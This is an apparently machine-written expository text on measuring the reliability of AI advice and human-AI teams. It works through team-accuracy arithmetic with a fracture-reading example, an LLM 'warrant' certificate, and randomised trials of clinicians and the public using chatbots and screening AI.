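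Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a test and the cases the system is used on. The clinic's low base rate is an example, and the arithmetic above corrects for it. That arithmetic fails if a new scanner changes the AI's error rates by changing how bones look in the images. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related puzzle from Frise: weather forecasts are more reliable now than twenty years ago, so a reliabilist must say which period counts. A software update raises the same question for the fracture reader, because the 90% was measured on the old version.

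Developers can test for shift by running the system on images from other hospitals, scanners or years. A good result is reassuring only about the shifts they tested, and average accuracy can stay the same even when the system's errors change in a dangerous way. Suppose that on a new scanner the AI catches only 25 of the clinic's 50 fractures, while its false alarms fall from 95 to 75. It classifies 25 + 875 = 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly, so its accuracy is still 90%, but it now misses half of the fractures.

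### Warrant for a single recommendation

All these methods need a reference standard, but many questions people ask chatbots have none, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a way to assess a single recommendation from a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, when nobody knows the right answer.

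They use "epistemic warrant" in a special sense, to mean the range of circumstances in which a recommendation has support. A refinement makes the original question more specific, for instance by asking about engineering students. An extension broadens it or moves it to a related case, such as high-school students. There are four categories:

- **No Warrant:** the recommendation lacks support even for the original question.
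- **Conditional Warrant:** it has support there, but not under some reasonable refinement.
- **Basic Warrant:** it has support under every reasonable refinement, but not under some reasonable extension.
- **Strong Warrant:** it has support under every reasonable refinement and extension.

Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave "support" and "reasonable" undefined. Since nobody can observe warrant directly, they estimate it from the model's behaviour and call the result a reliance certificate. The model chooses between two options and then goes through four tiers of tests, T0 to T3. It fails a tier if it reverses its preference even once.

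| Tier | What changes | Category if the first failure is here |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing; the model answers the same question ten more times | No Warrant |
| T1 | The wording, such as the order of the options, or "worse" in place of "better" | No Warrant |
| T2 | The question becomes narrower, in eight ways | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | The question becomes broader or shifts, in eight ways | Basic Warrant |

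A recommendation that passes all four tiers receives Strong Warrant.

The main dataset has 100 questions on 22 everyday and professional topics, none with a readily checkable answer. Of the seven models that answered them, the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, received No Warrant on 81 questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol received it on 25. Vardi and Sedoc also recruited 63 people, about 21 of whom answered each question, and measured how much they agreed. Stronger warrant was associated with more agreement for all seven models, significantly so for six. For those six, the rank correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Most of the predictive power came from the repetition, rewording and narrowing tests. Adding T3 did not significantly improve prediction for any model, though few recommendations reached the point where T3 could make a difference.

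The other dataset has 40 questions in ten sets of four, with one question per category in each set. Subject experts wrote five of the sets and checked the rest. For all six models tested, average warrant rose or stayed level from each expert category to the next, and the upward trend was significant for five. The exact match rates were less impressive, ranging from 30% for GPT-4.1 nano to 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that received No Warrant on every question would match 25%.

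The certificate also differs from the model's stated confidence. When asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, two models reported 100% confidence, but their answers failed both T0 and T1. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence on whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet its answer passed every tier.

### Whether stable answers are more likely to be true

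Instability limits how reliable a model can be. If a question has one right answer and the model picks each of two options half the time, it is right at most half the time. But a stable model can also be unreliable. A fracture reader that always answers "no fracture" gives the same answer however the image is altered, and it misses every fracture. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could receive Strong Warrant for every recommendation, and that repeating the tests would not expose a systematic error. They suggest first trying a model on varied questions to see whether it receives the same warrant category every time.

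Human agreement cannot establish whether an answer is correct, because people can agree on something false or disagree about something obvious. One question asked whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy. All seven models gave answers that stayed the same when the question was repeated or reworded, while people split 14 to 8. Coal is worse on almost any measure, so the split is weak evidence about the quality of the models' answers.

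The expert-designed questions come closer to testing whether answers are true. Experts named the better option for 30 of the 40 questions, and every model answer to those 30 that received more than No Warrant matched the experts' choice. This is encouraging, but we would also need to know how often the answers with No Warrant matched to tell whether the certificate separates good answers from bad ones.

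Stability is evidence of truth only if right answers are stable more often than wrong ones. Suppose researchers slightly brighten the developers' 1,000 images and run the fracture reader again. If 810 of its 900 right answers and 50 of its 100 wrong ones stay the same, then 810 of the 860 stable answers are right, or 94%. Only 64% of the unstable answers are right, so checking stability helps the clinician judge an answer. But if the wrong answers come from a systematic error, 90 of them might stay the same. Then 810 of the 900 stable answers are right, or 90%, which is the same as the reader's accuracy on all 1,000 images.

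Finding out which of these is closer to the truth for a given system requires testing it on cases with known answers. An organisation that wants to use certificates where no answers are known could first measure how well stability predicts correctness on similar questions that do have answers. It would then have to defend its choice of similar questions, which is the reference class problem again.

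## How the user's decisions change reliability

When a clinician overrules the fracture-reading AI on a yes-or-no question, she either corrects a mistake or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. How often she does each determines how much the team's accuracy differs from the AI's.

### The team accuracy formula

Three numbers determine how often the team is right:

- *a* is the AI's accuracy.
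- *k* is the chance that the final answer is right when the AI is right.
- *c* is the chance that the final answer is right when the AI is wrong.

The team and the AI are both right in a share a·k of all cases. The team is right and the AI wrong in a share (1 − a)·c. Adding the two gives the team's accuracy, T:

T = a·k + (1 − a)·c

Suppose two clinicians, Dr Adler and Dr Brook, each read 1,000 X-rays with the 90% system. It gives each of them 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Without the system, each would read 800 of the images correctly.

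Adler overrules the AI freely. Her final answer is right for 85% of the images the AI gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, so she is right 765 + 40 = 805 times and T = 0.805. The AI helps her slightly, but it would have been right 95 more times on its own.

Brook rarely overrules the AI. For her, k = 0.98 and c = 0.30, so she is right 882 + 30 = 912 times and T = 0.912. She corrects fewer of the AI's mistakes than Adler does, but she changes only 18 of its correct answers to wrong ones, while Adler changes 135.

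The team beats the AI if the user corrects more answers than she spoils, that is, if (1 − a)·c is greater than a·(1 − k). Dividing both sides by (1 − a)·(1 − k) gives the condition

c/(1 − k) > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right, which are 9 to 1 for a 90% system. A user therefore beats this system only if her rate of correcting mistakes is more than nine times her rate of spoiling correct answers. Adler's ratio is 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, and Brook's is 0.30/0.02, or 15. If a user never spoils a correct answer, k = 1 and the ratio is undefined, but she beats the AI if she corrects even one mistake.

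If the developers raise the AI's accuracy to 99%, the odds become 99 to 1, and Brook's ratio of 15 is no longer enough for the team to beat the AI. In 1,000 answers, she would correct 3 of the AI's 10 mistakes and spoil about 20 of its 990 correct answers, so the team would be right about 973 times and the AI alone 990 times. If she still corrected 30% of the mistakes, she would have to spoil fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 correct answers to beat the AI. Even someone who corrected every mistake would have to spoil fewer than 1 in 99 correct answers.

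In practice, k and c would probably change too. Brook might trust the better system more, which would raise k and lower c, and its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot. Anything that makes people more inclined to accept advice can both raise k and lower c. In the experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), explanations of the AI's answers often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with little net change.

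A user's k and c also depend on the mix of cases. Suppose Adler accepts 80% of the AI's correct "fracture" answers and 90% of its correct "no fracture" answers, and corrects 60% of its false alarms and 20% of its missed fractures. On the developers' images, half of which show a fracture, these habits produce her k of 0.85 and c of 0.40. In the walk-in clinic, where 5% of patients have a fracture, most of the AI's correct answers are "no fracture" and most of its mistakes are false alarms. The same habits there give a k of about 0.90 and a c of 0.58, and her accuracy rises from 80.5% to about 86%. A hospital therefore can't apply one clinic's team score to another without checking the base rate, even if nobody changes how they work.

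### Complementarity

A team can beat the AI and still do worse than the human alone, or the reverse. Complementarity requires it to beat both. In the formal version that Ferrario and colleagues use, L measures the errors made on a given set of cases, and a team achieves complementarity on that set if

L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

Brook's team outperforms both her and the AI, with an error rate of 8.8% compared with her 20% and the AI's 10%. Adler's team, with an error rate of 19.5%, outperforms only her.

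This yes-or-no definition ignores the size of the gain and the work needed to achieve it. Ferrario and colleagues therefore also measure how much better the team performs than the better partner alone, and subtract a penalty for the extra work. Brook's team makes 12 fewer mistakes per 1,000 images, but if she spends a minute on each image, those 1,000 images take her almost 17 hours. A hospital that requires at least one avoided mistake per hour of her time would not find this worthwhile.

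Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that complementarity requires the team to correct more of the AI's answers than it spoils, which is the condition derived above, and to correct more of the human's initial answers than it spoils. If the team always keeps an answer on which both partners agree, a simpler test is whether the human is right in more than half of the disagreements where the team sides with the human, and the AI is right in more than half of those where the team sides with the AI.

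Their counts from existing clinical studies illustrate the formula. For doctors looking for spinal fractures on X-rays, a was 0.78, k was 0.89 and c was 0.86, which gives a team accuracy of 0.88, well above the doctors' or the AI's alone. For radiologists reading knee scans with a simulated AI, a and k were both 0.80 and c was 0.66, so team accuracy was 0.77, lower than the AI's alone.

Campagner and colleagues suggest that failures like the one with the knee scans reflect a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee counts better fit a different explanation, that the radiologists were willing to contradict the AI but did so almost as often when it was right as when it was wrong. They kept their own answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they had been right and the AI wrong, and in 238 of the 284 cases where they had been wrong and the AI right.

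### Choosing an answer or reaching a new one

Some human-AI teams can only choose between the human's answer and the AI's, while others can reach a third answer by exchanging information. If the AI estimates the age of a child's bones at 10 years and the clinician estimates it at 12, she may settle on 11 and be closer to the true age than either estimate. The AI's suggestion of one kind of fracture may also remind her of another that neither had proposed.

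A team that only chooses between the clinician's answer and the AI's can't be right when both are wrong. If both make the same mistake on 20 of 1,000 images, the team can get at most 980 right. A team that can also reach a new answer doesn't have that limit, but it may reject a shared answer that was right. On a yes-or-no question, the only new answer is the opposite of the one both partners gave. In the spinal study, the doctors abandoned a shared answer in 26 of 288 decisions. The change was right 10 times and wrong 16 times.

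### Overlapping information

A clinician can correct the AI only if she notices something it missed, so c tends to be low when the two make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes also make agreement less informative. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect it in 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't have it. After a positive result from one of them, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If their errors are independent, positive results from both raise it to 83.1%. If the AI flags exactly the same patients as the doctor, the chance stays at 6.5%.

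Correlation neglect is economists' term for the mistake of treating overlapping sources as independent. Amin and colleagues model its effects on numerical estimates, and define overlap as the share of the AI's information that the user already has. An ideal user, who allows for the overlap, never does worse with the AI than without it. A user with correlation neglect always benefits if the overlap is below one half. If the overlap is higher, a weak AI makes her estimates worse, because she counts the same evidence twice and learns little new.

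In the same model, a strong enough AI does better alone than with such a user, unless she learns to use it better. The range of AI capability in which the team beats both partners can be narrow. If the user's own evidence is as precise as her background knowledge and the overlap is two-thirds, the team beats both only while the AI's evidence is between about 0.67 and 1.11 times as precise as hers. If the overlap is above three-quarters, the team doesn't beat both at any level of AI capability.

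Users also often don't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a user can be sure that using the AI will improve on her own estimates. She can find a cautious rule that guarantees an improvement if the AI's estimates have a known minimum relationship to the truth and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. If the errors do tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate human. On forecasting and social science questions, Byun and Wilder found that people and language models did tend to err in the same direction. Telling the models to look for what others had missed reduced this tendency but did not reliably remove it.

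A hospital cannot safely avoid these problems just by using a fixed rule to combine the clinician's stated probability with the AI's. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that even when both partners' probabilities are calibrated, any fixed rule for turning them into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate partner, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. To improve on always deferring to one partner without this risk, the hospital needs to know how the two partners' errors are related.

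### Measures of reliance

The share of the AI's answers that people follow is a poor measure of the human-AI team's accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right 66.7% of the time and users follow 66.7% of its recommendations. The team is always right if users reject only the AI's mistakes, but it is right 33.3% of the time if they reject only correct recommendations.

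Many researchers classify each decision by whether the user was right to accept or reject the AI's advice. Under the usual definitions, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) repeats, users over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues object that these definitions confuse following the AI too often or too rarely with failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

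The framework separates the two by looking at disagreements, since following the AI matters only when the user would have answered differently. Suppose a clinician and the AI disagree on 260 of 1,000 X-rays. The AI is right on 180 of these and the clinician on the other 80. Of the 740 X-rays they agree on, both are right on 720 and wrong on 20.

In 60 of the disagreements, the clinician can see a clear sign that supports her answer, such as a break in the outline of the bone, and she is right 45 times. In the other 200 she sees no such sign and is right 35 times. The best policy is to overrule the AI in the 60 cases and follow it in the 200, which gives 720 + 45 + 165 = 930 correct answers, compared with 900 from always following the AI. A team with this information can expect to gain at most those 30 extra correct answers by choosing between the two.

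Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the user sides with the AI. Under the best policy, it is 200/260, or 77%. To find how much a real user loses by siding with the AI too often or too rarely, they compare the best policy's score with the best score anyone could get at her reliance level. Any further shortfall, which they call discrimination loss, comes from overruling the AI in the wrong cases.

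| Overruled with a clear sign (of 60) | Overruled without one (of 200) | Correct answers (of 1,000) | Lost through the wrong reliance level | Lost through poor discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 930 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 910 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 904 | 26 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 884 | 0 | 46 |

The clinician who gets 884 right does worse than the AI alone, although she follows it exactly as often as she should. She needs help recognising when it is wrong, and urging her to trust it more or less would not address that. The clinician who gets 910 right overrules the AI only when she has a good reason, but she should do so more often.

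The example also shows what is wrong with the usual definitions. Even the clinician who gets 930 right accepts 35 wrong answers and rejects 15 right ones. Under those definitions, she over-relied 35 times and under-relied 15 times, but nobody with her information could expect to do better.

Guo and colleagues re-analysed one of the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and attributed most of the loss to poor discrimination, whereas the original paper had emphasised over-reliance. The size of the loss is uncertain because their main calculation treats almost every case as unique. This gives the ideal user something close to hindsight and exaggerates how much a real user could have gained. They reached the same conclusion about the cause of the loss with a coarser calculation that avoids this problem.

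### Reliability relative to the user

Adler and Brook see the same answers from the same AI, yet one is right 80.5% of the time and the other 91.2%. Computational reliabilism, as Durán and Formanek first stated it, attributes reliability to the computation alone, so it does not distinguish Adler from Brook. Schmidt and Blatt argue that this is a mistake because a belief based on a computer's output also depends on how the person interprets it, which makes the reliability that justifies the belief relative to that person.

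Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious. The same label can therefore contribute to a reliable process in one person and an unreliable one in another. Schmidt and Blatt call the reliability of the whole process "human-computer reliability" and distinguish it from "computer reliability", which is how often the system's own results are correct. In the formula, human-computer reliability corresponds to T and computer reliability to a.

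The formula supports their main point, because k and c are properties of a user working with a system and can differ greatly between users. But making reliability relative to the person brings back the generality problem. Brook may be more careful at nine in the morning than at the end of a night shift, so if reliability is relative to Brook, it could equally be relative to Brook when tired.

A narrow description also leaves little data. In Brook's first 100 X-rays, the AI makes about 10 mistakes. If she corrects 3 of them, her true correction rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%.

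Schmidt and Blatt mostly avoid this by speaking of kinds of user, such as developers, trained users and average users. An assessor then has to find out which differences between users matter. Skill at the task may be a poor guide. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found in its experiment that teams that were better at answering questions were not better at using AI to answer them. A hospital should therefore measure how well its clinicians use the fracture reader and group them by that, rather than by seniority alone.

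### The interaction as the unit of assessment

Ferrario and colleagues attribute reliability to the interaction between the person and the AI, regardless of which qualified person takes part. They treat past complementarity as evidence that the interaction is reliable, because it indicates that either partner alone would have done worse. They do not consider complementarity necessary or sufficient for reliability.

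A team can be reliable without complementarity. If the AI is perfect (a = 1), then T = k, and a user who accepts every answer is always right. This team is perfectly reliable, but it lacks complementarity because no team can make fewer errors than an AI that makes none.

Ferrario and colleagues call this a degenerate case and set it aside, but the problem also arises with imperfect systems. A clinician who copies an AI that is right 99% of the time is also right 99% of the time, but achieves no complementarity. Brook achieves it with the 90% system and is right 91.2% of the time. As AI systems improve, a lack of complementarity becomes weaker evidence that a team is unreliable. Ferrario and colleagues mention a looser definition that would count ties as complementarity. The copying clinician would then meet the definition, but meeting it would no longer show that the human contributed anything.

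Complementarity is not sufficient, because two poor performers can achieve it and still often be wrong. Suppose a clinician and an AI are each right 55% of the time. If k = 0.80 and c = 0.40, the team is right 0.44 + 0.18 = 62% of the time. This is seven points better than either alone, but the team is still wrong in 38% of cases. Adler's team is wrong in only 19.5% of cases, even though it does not achieve complementarity.

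A team can be reliable even if its AI is not, as Ferrario and colleagues point out. Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time, and its user decides correctly in 95% of the cases where it is right (k = 0.95) and 90% of the cases where it is wrong (c = 0.90). The team is then right 93% of the time. This can happen if the user takes each of the AI's answers as a reason to check the case again.

These cases raise doubt about how much evidence complementarity adds. Establishing it requires measuring how often the team is right, and that measurement is already the most direct evidence of the team's reliability. For example, learning that Brook's 91.2% is higher than both 80% and 90% does not raise the 91.2%.

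It may still indicate how the team will cope with change. If a new scanner lowers the AI's accuracy to 80% and Brook's k and c stay the same, her team will be right 84.4% of the time, compared with 80% for a clinician who copies the AI. But this assumes that she catches the new mistakes as readily as the old ones, which the hospital would have to test.

Treating the interaction as the unit also hides differences between users. If Adler and Brook read equal numbers of X-rays, the interaction is right about 86% of the time. An assessor can sensibly use that figure if she knows only that one of them made the judgement. If she learns that it was Adler, she has a defeater for the 86% figure and should use 80.5%. The proposal therefore works best if it incorporates Schmidt and Blatt's point by including the kind of user in the description of the interaction.

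*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) explains that averages can suggest complementarity when no individual achieves it. Suppose one clinician is right 94% of the time alone and ignores a 90% accurate AI, while another is right 70% of the time alone and copies it. Together they average 82% without the AI and 92% with it, so the average team beats both the average clinician and the AI. But the first clinician is no more accurate with the AI than without it, and the second is no more accurate than the AI. To detect this, the hospital has to compare each clinician's results with and without the AI.

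## What trials of people working with AI have found

Adler and Brook are imaginary, so their results show only what can happen when people use a reliable system. To find out what actually happens, researchers run randomised trials, which assign people by chance to work with or without the AI. Some of the largest of these trials have been in medicine.

### Members of the public using chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to play the patient in written scenarios. In one of the ten, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they had considered and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others supplied the lists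 of relevant conditions. Some participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

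Part of the loss happened before users had a good answer to accept or reject. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, far less often than when the models were given the full scenario. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely. In 16, the user's opening message left out relevant information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

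The rest of the loss came when participants wrote down their answers, because they often left out a relevant condition the chatbot had mentioned. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

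The team accuracy formula treats the AI's accuracy, *a*, as a fixed number. In these conversations, *a* depended on what people typed and fell from about 0.95 to about 0.69. A clinic whose patients describe their own symptoms to an AI therefore can't rely on an accuracy figure measured on complete case notes.

Common ways of testing a chatbot before release did not reliably predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while the people given that scenario scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, but they did well on different scenarios than people did. Their results on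 choosing the right action only weakly predicted the human results.

The participants were acting out someone else's symptoms, without the fear or pain of a real illness. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on exams but are unsure whether people using them will do any better.

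### Doctors using chatbots

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

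The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

The 92% came from a prompt that the researchers had carefully refined, whereas each physician decided what to ask the chatbot. A physician who typed a vague question may never have seen the answer that earned 92%. The trial therefore did not test whether doctors spoil good AI answers, although people often cite this result as proof that they do. The scores are shares of the available points, so 76% does not mean that physicians diagnosed 76% of the patients correctly.

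Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring to test whether a more structured way of working would help. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the clinician, set out where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after consulting the AI. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly higher.

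Clinicians gained 7 to 10 points from the same family of model that had added about 2 points in the earlier trial. The structured way of working is the most likely reason, although the clinicians in the later trial also had more experience with chatbots. The 75% baseline is a weakness because it comes from the first answers of the clinicians who then consulted the AI, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. The trial was also too small to settle which order is better, since it could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 10 points.

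Consulting the AI sometimes made clinicians' answers worse. Among those who answered before consulting it, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases afterwards and fell in 12.

The order also changed the AI's answers, even though the researchers had told the model to disregard the clinician's input. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them first, and 3% of the time when it had not. A clinician who shows the AI her diagnosis and treats its agreement as confirmation may be counting her own opinion twice.

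Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's may not protect a clinician's accuracy. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI grew steadily less reliable. Answering first did not improve their overall accuracy.

### Automation bias

When an AI is usually right, researchers have few chances to see how people respond to its errors. In some trials, they therefore plant errors in its advice to test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it.

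*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One case described a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease of the nerve-muscle junction. The altered recommendation gave her diagnosis as ALS, which is usually fatal, and cited a muscle test that was not in her case.

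Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given altered advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Only half of the recommendations in the altered group contained errors, so if these errors account for the whole effect, scores on the affected cases fell by about 28 points. The effect on participants who read the bad advice may be larger still, because only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

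The trial shows that trained physicians often fail to catch serious AI errors. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether training helps. No group worked without AI, so it also does not show whether a flawed AI is worse than none. The result mainly concerns *c*, the chance that the final answer is right when the AI is wrong. An AI that makes such errors in one case out of fifty would lower the average score much less.

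Image readers show the same weakness. The clearest example in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026), is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems used in clinics.

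A missing alert can mislead people too. Sánchez describes a study of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers caught a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. For the hospital with the fracture reader, the dangerous cases therefore include X-rays on which the AI answers "no fracture" as well as false alarms.

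Explanations of an AI system's predictions may not help people much when the system is biased. Bihorac cites a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which the diagnostic accuracy of 457 US clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Showing the clinicians which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

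Some of this also happens with human advice. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent either way, so a hospital that replaced the AI with a second doctor would not necessarily avoid the problem.

### Results across many experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that at least 20 of the experiments were in medicine. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but significantly worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that teams of physicians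 and AI did no better than the AI alone.

A team that does worse than the AI alone may still do better than the human alone, as Adler's team did. The meta-analysis is therefore no argument against a hospital giving its clinicians an AI, but its finding matters if the hospital is choosing between a team and the AI by itself.

The meta-analysis also doesn't establish that teams fall short because the AI is better than the people working with it. The AI's relative strength was not randomly assigned, so the experiments with a stronger AI may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, their users may have had no information that the AI lacked. A hospital whose clinicians can examine the patient's wrist as well as the X-ray might get a different result.

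### Trials in clinics and screening programmes

Written cases leave out much of ordinary medical work, such as examining patients and deciding what to ask them. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. Clinical officers train for a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) identifies the tool as GPT-4o. It checked the officers' electronic notes in the background and raised a red alert when it detected something incorrect or harmful.

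In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with the AI had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan, compared with officers without it. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients seen with the AI and 2.0% of patients seen without it. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that patients benefited, though it did not rule out a modest benefit.

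An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the AI's output mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged their decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. The AI's advice was usually good and the officers often failed to act on it, which is the opposite of automation bias. Both problems can occur in the same clinic, and a measure that reduces one may make the other worse.

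The best evidence of a successful human-AI team comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to one in which an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to Sánchez, the AI-supported procedure detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard procedure, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

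Extra detections could be misleading if the procedure found harmless cancers while missing dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI support, and the confidence interval, from 35% lower to 18% higher, stayed within that limit. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the procedure correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

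MASAI measured the whole procedure on ordinary patients, so a screening programme doesn't have to infer the team's performance from the AI's. But the trial had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, so it can't show complementarity, which requires the team to outperform both the AI alone and the radiologists alone. It also didn't measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

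Sánchez suggests that AI helped in MASAI but barely helped the physicians with GPT-4 because radiologists could check a marked spot on an image quickly, whereas checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Trials of colonoscopy fit this explanation. In one trial of 685 patients, software that points out possible growths during the procedure raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. No trial has tested the explanation directly. The results may also differ because MASAI's designers decided when the AI's output would trigger a second reading, whereas the physicians with GPT-4 had to work out for themselves how to use it.

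MASAI's result is for one version of one AI system, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares this version with version 2.1. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the older one to 87.1%. Such an upgrade changes which women get a second reader. It may well improve the procedure, but MASAI did not test the procedure with version 2.1.

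Moving a system to new sites can also change how it performs. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system caught more cancers than the first human reader in a retrospective test on 115,973 British mammograms. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the system needed a new threshold for flagging an image.

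### Loss of skill

A team's record can also go out of date because the people's skills change. If clinicians practise a skill less once an AI helps them, they may become worse at it, which researchers call deskilling.

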